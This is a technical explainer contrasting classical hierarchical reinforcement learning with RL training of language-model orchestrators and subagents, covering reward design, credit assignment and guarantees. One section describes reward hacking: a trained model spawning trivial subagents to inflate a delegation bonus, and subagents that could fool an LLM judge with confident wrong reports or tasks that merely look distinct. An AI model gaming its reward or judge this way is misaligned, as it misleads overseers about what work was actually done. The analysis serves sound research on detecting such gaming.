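# How training a language-model orchestrator differs from classical hierarchical reinforcement learning

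## The two kinds of system and the premises to check

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent makes decisions at two or more levels. An upper level, the manager, sets intermediate goals, and a lower level, the worker, takes the small steps meant to reach them. Researchers have built such systems since the early 1990s, mostly for mazes, video games and simulated robots. Since 2025, developers have used reinforcement learning to train large language models for a role that looks similar to the manager's. The model splits a task, hands the parts in plain language to other model instances, and combines the answers. The instance that delegates is the orchestrator, and the instances that carry out the parts are its subagents.

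The two arrangements look alike on a diagram, so people cite the older results as precedent for the newer systems. They cite some results as encouragement (a hierarchy explores faster) and others as a warning (two levels that learn at once disrupt each other's learning). Both kinds of result depended on conditions in the original experiments that the experimenters often had no reason to state. A reader of such a citation should check which of those conditions still hold when the lower level is a language model.

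### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each available action a probability in each state. Many tasks come in episodes, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, describe as repeated trials that each end with a reset. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually shrinks the later ones:

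return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If the only reward is a 1 on the tenth step and γ is 0.9, the return at the start is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

When a reward arrives on the tenth step, it is hard to tell which of the ten actions earned it. This is the credit assignment problem. The usual tool for it is the advantage, which measures how much better an action or a whole episode did than a baseline. The update makes behaviour with a positive advantage more likely and behaviour with a negative advantage less likely. The baseline is often a learned estimate of the state's value, which is the return the agent can expect from that state.

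A language model fits the same frame. The state is the text in its context window, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model itself. When the model writes a search query, an outside program runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model usually receives one reward, after a program or a second model grades its final answer. A reward that depends only on the final result is called an outcome reward.

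To turn the grade into an advantage, many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts one task K times, the grader gives each attempt a reward, and the advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_K)) / std(r₁, …, r_K)

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and score 1, while the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets roughly +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The basic form of the method assigns that number to every token the model wrote during the attempt. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, no attempt differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the task in that round. GRPO uses the group's mean as the baseline, so it needs no learned value estimate. Zhang (2026) credits this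 simplicity for making GRPO the default in most of the multi-agent papers covered in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of how developers train teams of language models.

### The feudal system

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993) proposed organising learning as a chain of command. Dayan and Hinton divided a square maze into quarters, divided each quarter into quarters again, and put a manager in charge of each region at each level. A manager can order the level below it to move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring region, or to search for the goal inside the current one. The order becomes part of the state the lower level uses to choose its actions, so it learns separately what to do under each order.

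Two rules govern the chain. Under reward hiding, a worker is rewarded only for obeying its manager. It gets no reward if it fails at its subgoal, even if its actions happen to satisfy the manager's own aim, and it gets the full reward for reaching a subgoal that turns out to be useless. Under information hiding, each level sees only what it needs to make its own choices. The worker does not know what task the manager received from above, and the level above the manager does not know how the manager carried out that task. Dayan and Hinton add that a manager still has to know when its order counts as fulfilled and roughly what it took to fulfil it.

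Reward hiding protects the worker's learning from the manager's mistakes. Early in training, the manager's orders are close to random, and most don't lead to the goal. A worker sent to the wrong quarter of the maze still learns how to get there, so the lower levels can become competent before the system has found the goal. The manager's learning is also protected, because it updates its estimates only when the levels below did what it ordered, and not when they succeeded by doing something else.

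In this design, orders are arbitrary signals that mean nothing to the worker at first. After training, an order means whatever the worker has learned to do in response.

Dayan and Hinton compared the system with ordinary Q-learning, a method without levels that estimates the return of each action in each state, on a maze of 32 by 32 squares. The feudal system was slower at first because it wasted many low-level actions while the lower levels learned what the orders required. Later it learned to reach the goal much faster. The same pattern appeared when the goal was moved, because the workers already knew how to get around. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either method and asked readers to interpret the learning curves with care. They also said the design depends on a sensible division of the problem, preferably one that the space itself suggests. On some tasks it is very inefficient,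 since each worker has to learn to carry out every order its manager might give, including the pointless ones.

Not all early hierarchies used reward hiding. Dayan and Hinton describe a system that Jameson had built independently, in which both levels received the same reward from the world, and which learned to balance a pole for long periods. Citing "hierarchical reinforcement learning" therefore doesn't specify how the worker was rewarded.

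### Options and goal-conditioned workers

Sutton and colleagues gave the field its most widely used formal language. An option is a course of action that lasts for a variable number of steps and has three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy that picks actions, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example of opening a door, the option is available where there is a door, its policy reaches for the knob and turns it, and it ends when the door is open. A single ordinary action is an option that lasts one step, so an upper-level policy can choose among single actions and longer options in the same way.

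Their demonstration uses a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with options that take the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its exits. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with these options found a complete and optimal policy after two rounds of calculation, while planning with single steps extended the region of correct values by only one cell per round. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the planner needed single steps as well, because the hallway options alone could never solve the task. A set of subgoals speeds up learning when it suits the task, but a poorly matched set can rule out the best solution.

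A designer can supply an option's policy, or the agent can learn it. To have the agent learn it, Sutton and colleagues assign a value to each place where the option may end, for instance 1 for the intended hallway and 0 for any other place outside the room. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, calls such a signal an option reward and distinguishes it from the environment's reward. The lower level receives this subgoal-reaching reward for getting where it was told to go, whether or not the whole task succeeds.

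A designer can train one policy that takes the subgoal as an input, instead of storing a separate policy for each menu item. This policy, called a goal-conditioned worker, is written π(a | s, g) for action a, state s and subgoal g. Its subgoals come from a fixed goal space, such as all positions in a maze, and practice reaching some positions can help it reach others nearby. Neural-network systems based on the feudal system often represent the subgoal as a vector.

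One example is a maze of four rooms with a prize somewhere in the north-east room. The manager picks a room, the worker walks, and the worker earns a reward of 1 if it ends up inside that room. The manager earns its reward only when the agent finds the prize. At the start of training, the worker cannot reliably walk to any room.

### One orchestrated episode

Suppose a user gives a language-model orchestrator the names of five companies and asks what year each was founded and which is oldest. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) clearly describes the parts of such an episode, although its orchestrator learned by imitating expert examples, not by reinforcement learning.

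The episode starts with the user's question in the orchestrator's context. The orchestrator then writes a delegation, which in Ruan and colleagues' design has four fields: an instruction stating the aim and what counts as success, the background the subagent should have, the tools it may use, and the model that will run it. For one company, the instruction might be "Find the year this firm was founded, prefer the firm's own records, and report the source."

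A subagent then starts with a fresh context that contains the instruction and the background but not the rest of the orchestrator's history. It searches, opens pages, and perhaps follows a wrong lead about a firm with a similar name, and all that text goes into its own context window rather than the orchestrator's. When it stops, it returns a report, typically a short summary with any files or references it gathered and any error messages.

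The orchestrator receives the report as more text in its context. It may accept the year, or, if the subagent has given the date of a merger, it may delegate the question again with a more precise instruction. Ruan and colleagues' orchestrator can only delegate or finish. In other systems the orchestrator can also search directly or start many subagents at once; Moonshot says its Kimi K2.5 runs up to 100. The orchestrator then combines the five years into one answer, which a grader compares with a reference. The outcome reward is 1 if all five years and the name of the oldest firm are right, and 0 otherwise.

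GRPO runs the whole episode several times from the same question and uses the formula above to turn the grades into advantages. It remains open which agent's tokens those advantages should apply to.

### Whose weights change

Developers answer that in one of three ways. The first is to use frozen subagents and train only the orchestrator. Zhang calls this the cheapest and most common arrangement and gives the example of Puppeteer, which trains a central dispatcher over fixed agents. The subagents may start as copies of the orchestrator, but their weights don't change during training. The drawback is that if the subagents are bad at finding founding dates, the orchestrator can learn to write better instructions or ask twice, but it can't make them better at searching.

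A developer can also train the orchestrator and subagents as separate models, each with its own weights and updates. Both levels can then improve and specialise, but each has to learn while the other's behaviour is changing, a problem that much of the classical literature addresses.

In the remaining regime, the orchestrator and subagent share one set of weights and are trained jointly. Only the prompt and context determine which role the model has. An update from a subagent's search tokens therefore changes the orchestrator too. Zhang's example is MATPO, which computes advantages separately for each role.

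Zhang instead groups training methods mainly by how they compute advantages, which puts MATPO in the same class as M-GRPO, a method that gives the upper and lower layers separate advantage signals. That grouping suits a survey of algorithms, but ownership of the weights matters more for judging a classical precedent, because it determines whether the lower level changes during training and whether it can change independently of the upper one.

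### How far the classical theory reaches

Researchers who cite hierarchical reinforcement learning sometimes treat an orchestrator as a hierarchical agent in the technical sense, to which the framework's theorems apply. Zhang compares several formal frameworks with what language-model teams do and gives hierarchical reinforcement learning a modest role, as an analogy for the orchestrator's delegation actions. The analogy draws on the idea of an upper policy that chooses actions of long duration. Zhang argues that hierarchical reinforcement learning usually takes those actions as defined in advance, whereas an orchestrator creates subagents as it goes along, and they exchange messages, call tools and return summaries.

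A single author makes this argument from definitions, without an experiment, and it can be disputed on the same grounds. The theory does not require a short menu of options, and Klissarov and colleagues explicitly allow infinite sets. If the subagents are frozen, any given instruction with its background produces a fixed pattern of behaviour and a point at which the subagent stops and reports, which is close to the definition of an option. An instruction such as "find the year in which this firm was founded" could therefore arguably count as one.

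The relabelling does not carry over the guarantees. The central theorem of Sutton and colleagues concerns a fixed set of options, each run to its end before the next choice. Their convergence results for learning need conditions like those of ordinary Q-learning, where the agent tries every choice in every state repeatedly. An orchestrator that composes free text will hardly ever write the same instruction in the same context twice. If the subagents are also being trained, the set of options is no longer fixed, because the same instruction produces different behaviour as they learn. Zhang's verdict therefore holds in practice, even if the formal distinction is less sharp than it looks. Zhang also sketches a framework in which the number of agents can change during an episode, but uses it to organise a taxonomy and gives no convergence results. The survey thus has no replacement for the older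 theorems, and a classical result is relevant only where its particular premises hold.

### Five questions for any classical result

1. Can a program measure whether the lower level has reached its subgoal? In the maze it compares the worker's position with the room that the manager picked. A subagent's report that a firm dates from 1987 offers no such comparison during the episode, and a fluent wrong answer looks like a right one.

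2. What does the lower level earn its reward for? The worker in the maze earns it for entering the room. A subagent may earn nothing because it is frozen, or it may receive the grade of the whole answer, including the four years that other subagents looked up.

3. What could the lower level do before training began? The worker could not walk to a room. The subagent could already read an instruction and run a search, so a result that depends on the slow growth of basic skills may have little left to explain.

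4. Does the lower level share weights with the upper one? Manager and worker in the classical designs learn separate policies, and either can change while the other stays put. With shared weights there is no update to the subagent that leaves the orchestrator alone.

5. What does the upper level see, and what does it earn? The feudal manager sees a coarse map, learns whether the worker obeyed, and has a true reading of where the agent ended up. The orchestrator sees whatever the subagents chose to write, and its reward may depend on the final answer alone or also on how it delegated.

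## Can reaching a subgoal be measured?

In most classical systems, a program can use subtraction to measure whether the worker has reached a subgoal. The manager picks a point or a direction in the goal space, where the agent's state also has coordinates. The difference between the two becomes the worker's reward. The program can calculate this at every step, without anyone judging how well the worker did. Several training methods and some of the theory depend on that subtraction, so anyone who cites them as precedent for language models needs a substitute for it.

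### Goals as vectors

FeUdal Networks is a neural-network system for video games in which the manager outputs a direction, and the agent's state should move that way. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, reward the worker with the cosine of the angle between that direction g and the actual change in the state s, averaged over the last c steps:

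worker reward = (1/c) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), for i = 1 to c

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Suppose the state has two coordinates, the goal direction is (3, 4), and the state changes by (3, 0). The dot product is 9 and the lengths are 5 and 3, so the cosine is 9/15, or 0.6. A change straight along (3, 4) would score 1, and a change in the opposite direction would score −1. The length of the change doesn't affect the score. Vezhnevets and colleagues preferred directions to positions because a worker can change the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary position. The same direction, such as swimming up for air in a submarine game, can also be useful in many situations.

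HIRO measures distance instead. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk through mazes and push blocks. The manager requests a change g in the position readings of the body and limbs, and the worker's reward is the negative distance that remains:

worker reward = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

With the same numbers, the robot starts at (0, 0), the manager requests (3, 4), and one step takes the robot to (3, 0). The remaining gap is (0, 4), so the reward is −4. Standing still would have earned −5, and arriving would have earned 0. The gap (0, 4) then becomes the goal for the next step, so the target stays in place until the manager picks a new one. Nachum and colleagues stress that the worker gets a usable signal immediately, before it can reach any goal and before the task itself has given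 any reward.

HIRO's worker receives only the reward for reaching subgoals, while the FeUdal worker receives a weighted sum of the task's reward and the cosine reward. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe this as a softer approach than the reward hiding of Dayan and Hinton. A result from FeUdal Networks is therefore weak evidence about workers that never receive the task's reward.

A designer can also give the manager a fixed set of messages to choose from, each standing for a predefined reward function. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019), one manager directs several workers at once this way. In one task, the manager sees which of 12 landmarks the worker should visit but cannot move, while the worker can move but doesn't know the target. If the manager sends the message for landmark 5, the worker's reward becomes its negative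 distance from landmark 5, even if that is the wrong landmark. The manager's reward depends on the worker's distance from the correct landmark.

After training, this system averaged −7.79 per episode, compared with −15.96 for MADDPG, a method in which both agents share the task's reward and train with access to each other's observations and actions. With only three landmarks, the two methods scored about the same, at −6.63 and −6.58. The advantage also depended on a rule that made the manager repeat each message for several steps. Without that rule, the system did about as well as MADDPG, so the subgoal-reaching reward was not enough by itself to produce the advantage.

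Ahilan and Dayan's result depends on the manager having an adequate set of subgoals to choose from. They suggest future work on agents that construct and agree on a language for setting goals. An orchestrator has such a language from the start, but no table that assigns a reward function to each sentence.

A goal space can be numeric and still work poorly. The FeUdal manager learns its own state space during training, so what a direction means can change while the worker is learning to follow it. Nachum and colleagues avoided this in HIRO by using raw observations as goals, and report substantially better results than with learned goal spaces. Later work returned to learned spaces and tried to make them more stable. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning* (2024), for example, reports that its method makes the worker's reward more stable. Even when the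 goal space is poor, though, the program in each of these systems computes the reward exactly.

### What else depends on numeric goals

The FeUdal manager, like its worker, learns from the cosine similarity between the goal and the change in state. If c steps turn out better than the manager's value estimate predicted, the update turns the goal toward the direction in which the state moved, or away from it if they turn out worse. The manager can learn without tracing the worker's individual actions because goals and state changes are vectors in the same space.

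HIRO uses the shared space to reuse old experience. Its records contain entries such as "the manager requested (3, 4), and the robot ended up 3 to the east." A less skilled version of the worker produced that entry, and the present worker might respond to (3, 4) by going to (3, 4). The old entry would then mislead the manager about what that request achieves. HIRO therefore replaces the goal in the entry with the one most likely to make the present worker take the recorded actions. It considers ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually occurred, and eight random points around that change. It keeps the candidate for which the present worker's actions have the smallest total squared difference from the recorded ones. In the example, the stored request probably becomes something close to (3, 0).

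Other researchers have also found that relabelling works. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reimplemented HIRO and found that relabelling produced an improvement similar to the one originally reported. In a maze test, *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) found that relabelling sped up learning, and that HIRO's version did better than simply replacing the goal with the outcome.

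HIRO's step of scoring candidate goals would carry over to text. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so a program can calculate how likely the current subagent would have been to produce an old transcript under a different instruction. Generating the candidate instructions is harder. HIRO generates candidate goals by subtracting one state from another and adding noise, which can't be done with a founding date and a list of web pages. A second model would have to read the transcript and write instructions that might have led to it.

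Numeric goals also support guarantees about performance. A goal space usually leaves something out. For example, a manager that can set only positions as goals cannot specify that the worker should arrive slowly. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) bounds the loss in return from such omissions. This loss is the largest difference in return, over all starting states, between the best policy that can use any low-level behaviour and the best policy that can act only by setting goals.

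Their simplest theorem concerns a manager that sets a goal at every step. Suppose that for every state and every action, some goal makes the worker do something with nearly the same effect. "Nearly" means that the two probability distributions over the next state differ by at most ε in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Then

loss ≤ 2γ R_max ε / (1 − γ)²

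where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the factor in front of ε is 180. An ε of 0.01 therefore costs at most 1.8, on a scale where returns run from −10 to 10. Once ε passes about 0.11, the bound is larger than any gap that could occur and carries no information.

Nachum and colleagues extend the theorem to goals that last several steps, and then show how to learn a goal space with a small loss. Learning that space requires a worker reward whose main term is the negative distance between the state reached and the goal, so anyone who applies the method to text subgoals has to supply that distance. *HIQL* (2023) proves a related result, that in deterministic environments a compressed goal is sufficient for choosing actions if the optimal value function can be computed from it. The goals are again states.

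The simplest theorem does not need a distance. With frozen subagents, its condition can naturally be read as requiring that, for every behaviour the task might need, some instruction produces roughly the same effect. This may hold for many behaviours, but the theorem requires it for all of them in every state, and one behaviour that no instruction can elicit may push ε close to 1.

### A subgoal in plain language

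Suppose the orchestrator in the five-company example writes, "Find when the company was founded and check it against a second source." The subagent reports that the company was founded in 1987 and names two web pages.

The subgoal is an instruction and the outcome is a report, so they have no shared coordinates from which to compute a distance. Whether the subagent succeeded also depends on a fact about the company that may not be in either agent's context. During training, the developer has a reference answer to the whole question, which in this case happens to include the founding year. But the orchestrator chooses how to split the task. If it asks a subagent to list the company's early directors, or to decide which of two registers is more reliable, the reference answer contains nothing to compare with the report.

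Partial success has no definition either. A robot 4 units from its target is closer than one 5 units away. A subagent that finds the right year in one source and never looks for a second has done part of the job, but the instruction doesn't specify whether to score that 0.5 or 0.9. If the correct year is 1987, an answer of 1988 is close but still wrong, while an answer of 2004, the year of a merger, might show that the subagent found the right company but misread its history. A subagent can also follow the instruction exactly without verifying the year, if its second source copied the date from the first.

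Wording is an unreliable guide to whether two text subgoals are the same. In HIRO, the goals (3, 4) and (3, 4.1) are almost identical. But changing the single word "founded" to "incorporated" in a question about a company leaves the right answer the same for some companies and moves it by decades for others. "In what year did this business start?" shares few words with the original question but probably means the same thing. Whether two texts express the same subgoal can therefore depend on facts about the company that neither text contains.

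This is less of a problem for the subagent's behaviour than for its reward. A language model has already learned to treat many paraphrases alike, so it doesn't need nearby coordinates to respond sensibly to a new instruction. The program that computes the reward can't use this ability unless it also relies on a language model.

One such approach is to compare embeddings, the vectors a model computes for texts so that similar meanings lie close together. Klissarov and colleagues include embedding similarity among the ways of using pretrained models in hierarchical systems. This restores a numeric distance, but the distance measures how related two texts are, and the reward has to depend on whether the result is correct. A report that gives 1987 and one that gives 1988 are likely to have very similar embeddings because they are about the same subject, even if only one year is correct.

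### Exact checks and model-written checks

A program can check exactly whether a subgoal has been reached if the environment records the relevant information. TextCraft is a simplified, text-only version of Minecraft in which the player collects materials and crafts items from recipes. If the subgoal is to have six birch planks, a program can check the inventory. The commands and observations are text, but the subgoal is an item and a count. The check is reliable because the designers restricted subgoals to things the environment records, which again gives them a fixed goal space.

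A language model can write the program that checks whether a subgoal has been reached. *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) gave a language model 50 example games of TextCraft and asked it for two Python functions. One splits a game into stages with a subgoal for each. The other takes an inventory and a subgoal and returns 1 if the inventory satisfies the subgoal and 0 if not. These functions were then used to train a small manager and a small worker, without calling the language model again. The worker's reinforcement learning gives more weight to shorter attempts among those that reach the subgoal, and no weight to failed attempts.

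The trained pair crafted the target item in 56% of games. The rate was 58% with subgoals that Lu and colleagues defined by hand, and 28% for a worker with no subgoals. In this setting, the model's functions were nearly as good as a designer's.

In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues replaced a quarter of the item names in the subgoals with those of other items and left the completion check unchanged. Success on the whole task fell to 9%, below the 28% without any subgoals. The check still measured accurately whether the worker had obtained the listed items, but they were often the wrong items.

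A yes-or-no check also provides less information than a distance. A worker that never reaches its subgoal gets the same result every time, however close it came. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* points out that the binary reward used in an earlier system makes the worker's feedback much sparser. Lu and colleagues reduced the problem by first training the worker to imitate example games.

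Work on turning language into reward functions might appear to close the gap, since it starts from plain sentences. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, ask GPT-4o to write reward code for both levels of a hierarchical agent. One of their instructions, for a simulated kitchen, tells the agent to keep away from a stool while it is on its way to pick up or put down an egg. The worker's reward then has two parts:

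worker reward = reward for completing the subtask + reward for following the instruction

GPT-4o writes only the second part. The designers supply the first part and a finite list of subtasks, such as picking up an egg. The language describes how the agent should carry out a subtask, and the program can already check whether the agent completed it.

Qian and colleagues also use the supplied reward to screen the generated code. They generate several candidate rewards, discard those that don't run or that refer to variables the environment lacks, and train a worker on each of the rest. They keep a worker only if it still completes its subtasks often enough according to the supplied reward. Of the agents that passed filters like these and finished the kitchen task, 75% followed the stool instruction as well as possible. None did when GPT-4o wrote a single reward with no access to the current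 subtask. That code typically applied the penalty only when the agent picked something up or put it down, so the agent still walked past the stool.

Code that checks the founding-date subtask could test little more than whether the report contains a four-digit year and links to two different websites. A report that gave the merger date and cited two pages with the same mistake would pass. The environment has no variable that records the true year, and no supplied completion reward that would reveal the faulty check.

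### A local reward for subagents

The remaining substitute is to have a model read the subagent's work and decide whether it succeeded. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses such a judge in two of its three main experiments, and its method (RAO) has the closest equivalent to the classical worker's reward. The orchestrator and all subagents share one set of weights. An orchestrator can start subagents, which can start their own, so the episode becomes a tree with the original task at its root.

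Each agent in the tree earns a reward by the same rule:

reward = own success + λ × (share of its immediate subagents that succeeded)

Success is a number between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of a bonus for good delegation. With λ = 0.4, an agent that solves its task with four subagents, three of them successful, earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. If the agent fails but all its subagents succeed, it earns 0.4. A subagent that delegates nothing earns only its own success score.

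RAO turns the reward into an advantage by subtracting a baseline. The system attempts each task eight times, and every agent in one attempt's tree has the same baseline, which is the average reward of the root orchestrators in the other seven. If λ is 0 and every root orchestrator fails, the baseline is 0, so a subagent that solved its own subtask gets an advantage of +1 and the model learns from it. Under GRPO with only the final grade, the model would learn nothing from these eight attempts. RAO therefore lets subagents learn early, as feudal workers do.

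The baseline depends on how hard the whole task is, not how hard the subtask is. If six of the other seven orchestrators succeed, the baseline rises to about 0.86, so a successful subagent gets only +0.14 while a failed one gets −0.86. Gandhi and colleagues prove that the baseline does not bias the update, because the attempts are independent of each other, but they acknowledge that it may be noisier than some alternatives. They chose it because subtasks differ from one attempt to the next, which leaves no natural group for comparison.

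How success is measured depends on the task. In TextCraft-Synth, a harder version of TextCraft with invented recipes, the environment checks success exactly. Oolong-Real consists of questions about very long transcripts of *Dungeons & Dragons* games, and DeepDive consists of questions that take several dependent web searches to answer. On both, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judges the subagents.

| Benchmark | What a subagent receives | Who decides if it succeeded | λ | Trained single agent | Trained recursive agent |
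|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth | Items and counts, with optional text | The environment | 0 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Oolong-Real | A text goal and a piece of the transcript | GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.203 | 0.320 |
| DeepDive | A text goal | GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The scores are success rates, except on Oolong-Real, where they are average rewards with partial credit. Gandhi and colleagues set λ to 0 when the untrained model already delegated well enough to get started, and added the bonus on Oolong-Real to encourage delegation early in training. If neither an exact check nor a judge is available, RAO can use the whole task's success as each agent's success, which amounts to a broadcast reward.

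On TextCraft-Synth, the difference was largest on the hardest tasks, which were longer than any in training. The recursive agent solved 88% of them and the single agent solved 20%. The DeepDive result is based on only 50 questions, with a gap of eight between the agents, and the recursive agent took about 18 times as long on the questions both solved. On a simple email-search task, the single agent caught up with the recursive agent by the end of training.

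The recursive agent in these comparisons also has more contexts to work in, so they don't isolate the effect of the local reward. Gandhi and colleagues isolated it in an ablation on TextCraft-Synth. The version trained with a separate success check for each subagent reached 89%, and the version in which every subagent received the orchestrator's reward reached 79%. Both versions gave each level of the tree the same total weight in the update, so that the more numerous subagents didn't dominate it. Without that weighting, the figures were 75% and 61%. The local reward therefore added 10 to 14 percentage points, though the comparison gives one figure per version and no spread over repeated runs. The environment also had exact checks, and its subgoals were lists of items. The result supports the classical idea that a lower level learns faster from its own accurately measured success, but it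 doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if a judge measured that success.

### Satisfying the judge instead of the subtask

Gandhi and colleagues did catch their system exploiting a reward that relied on an exact check. In a variant with λ = 0.4, they based the delegation bonus on the number of subagents that succeeded instead of the share that succeeded. The model learned to start many subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Each subagent succeeded, but training steps became steadily slower, and success on the whole task collapsed after about 40 steps. When the bonus depends on the share, extra subagents don't increase it. The delegating agent still has some reason to choose easy subtasks, because a single trivial one is enough for the full bonus.

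A judge can also mark a subtask as successful when it failed. When GPT-5-mini judges the answer to a complete DeepDive question, it receives the correct answer for comparison. Its prompt for subtasks asks whether the answer is correct but mentions no correct answer, and usually none is recorded for a subtask that the model has just invented. A subagent that reports the wrong merger date in a confident tone, with two sources, could therefore receive a 1. If the orchestrator then gives a wrong final answer, it loses its own success reward, but the subagent keeps its reward, so training makes that kind of report more likely.

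Reward hiding has the same structure, but it was harmless in the maze because the worker had reached the place it was sent to. When the measurement of a subgoal can be wrong, rewarding the subagent without regard to the final result removes a signal that might have exposed the error.

Agents could also exploit the judge's instructions. On Oolong-Real, the judge, GPT-5-mini, must fail a subagent that finds its answer by string matching, even if the answer is right, and pass only those that print the text and either read it or delegate the reading. A subagent could print the text and then guess, but a wrong guess would be easier to catch than on DeepDive because the judge can check the answer against the same piece of transcript. Under the DeepDive prompt, the judge must fail an agent that passes nearly its whole task to a subagent, which suggests the designers expected this behaviour or had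 seen it. An agent could respond by writing subtasks that merely look distinct and useful.

Gandhi and colleagues do not report how often GPT-5-mini's verdicts were right or test whether the trained subagents had learned to exploit the judge. The complete tasks are scored against reference answers, and those scores rose, so any exploitation was not severe enough to cancel the benefits of recursive training. The judge may have usually been right, or it may have contributed little while the rest of the method produced the improvement.

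A developer could measure this directly in TextCraft-Synth by training the subagents on GPT-5-mini's verdicts and recording the exact check without using it for the reward. If the judge's pass rate rose more than the exact success rate, the gap would show how much the subagents had learned to satisfy the judge without passing the exact check. The result would probably understate the problem for web research, since a false claim about an inventory is much easier to spot than a wrong founding date.

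## What are the workers and subagents rewarded for?

A reward for reaching subgoals limits what a worker can gain from learning. When the manager sets subgoal g, training pushes the worker to maximise

E[ r(s₁, g) + γ r(s₂, g) + … + γᵀ⁻¹ r(s_T, g) ]

where r is the subgoal-reaching reward and T is the step at which the subgoal ends. The reward for the whole task does not appear in this expression. If a designer moves the prize from the north-east room of the maze to the south-west room, the manager should give different orders, but the best way to walk to any given room stays the same. Nothing after step T appears either, so the worker gains nothing by influencing later events.

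The worker has no incentive to steer its manager's next decision, or to pursue the whole task by a route the manager did not choose, which is attractive in an agent that carries out delegated work. Someone who cites the feudal literature as a reason to expect subagents to follow their instructions is relying on this property, even if they don't say so.

The property holds for the best policy, but training may produce a different one. The manager chooses which subgoals the worker practises, and its choices follow the task reward, so the worker may learn to walk well near the prize and badly elsewhere. Ending the worker's return at step T is also a design decision. If the return continued into the next subgoal, the worker could increase it by finishing each subgoal where the manager tends to set an easy one next. The worker's reward would still come entirely from subgoals, but it would have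 an incentive to influence which ones the manager sets.

The bound also applies only to what a worker achieves, not to how it does so. A worker earns the same reward for entering a room whether it walked around a stack of crates or knocked it over. The kitchen agents that Qian and colleagues trained needed a second reward to keep them away from the stool. A subagent that earns 1 for a correct founding year earns it whether it opened three web pages or sent ten thousand requests to a small firm's website. If a language model's verdict replaces the measured distance, the best policy is whichever one gets a favorable verdict.

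### What the bound costs

A worker that ignores everything after its subgoal can make the whole task harder. Dietterich (2000) formalized this problem in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. In his MAXQ method, a programmer divides the task into subtasks, defines when each one is finished, and sets a local reward for finishing it. He proves that the learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A hierarchically optimal policy is the best for the whole task among all those the hierarchy allows, and it may require a subtask to be done less well.

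A room has two doors. Door A is 3 steps away, and the goal is 10 steps beyond it. Door B is 5 steps away, and the goal is 4 steps beyond it. A worker rewarded for leaving the room as quickly as possible takes door A and reaches the goal in 13 steps. A worker rewarded for keeping the whole trip short takes door B and reaches the goal in 9. Both trips fit the same hierarchy of leaving the room and then walking to the goal, so the extra 4 steps come from the local reward.

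Dietterich remarks that earlier researchers had not noticed the problem because their subtasks each had a single end state, and the problem cannot arise in that case. Here, ordering the worker to leave by door B would remove it. The programmer could instead attach a value to each exit. If every step carries a penalty of 1, and the final penalty is 10 at door A and 4 at door B, the total is 13 through A and 9 through B, so the worker chooses B. But the final penalties are the remaining distances to the goal, which the agent was supposed to learn, and they change whenever the goal moves.

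Dayan and Hinton found a similar problem in their maze, where the trained system moved north at some squares when another move would have been better. They attributed this to how they had divided the space. They also noted that a worker that knew the orders its manager had received could sometimes do better by bypassing the manager. But if every worker knew its manager's orders, each would face a problem as large as the original one. Dietterich adds that the feudal algorithm does not converge to any well-defined optimal policy, so it lacks even the guarantee of recursive optimality.

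Designers accept these drawbacks because a local reward lets a subtask ignore much of the world. For example, a robot's route often doesn't depend on what it is carrying. In Dietterich's three test domains, MAXQ learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning when its subtasks left out such irrelevant details. When the subtasks kept those details, MAXQ did about as well as an earlier hierarchical method, or worse. Klissarov and colleagues describe the same tradeoff across the field, where hierarchical agents typically give up some performance to learn from less data.

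Rewarding a worker for the whole trip helps only if it can see the information that the right choice depends on. Suppose the goal is in its original place in half the episodes. In the other half, it is 4 steps beyond door A and 10 beyond door B, so the trip takes 7 steps through A and 15 through B. A worker that doesn't know the destination averages 10 steps through A and 12 through B, so it learns to use door A every time, even in the episodes where that takes 13 steps. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), which also explains the distinction using a choice of exits, notes that a MAXQ programmer can obtain hierarchical optimality where it matters by passing the relevant features to the subtask as parameters.

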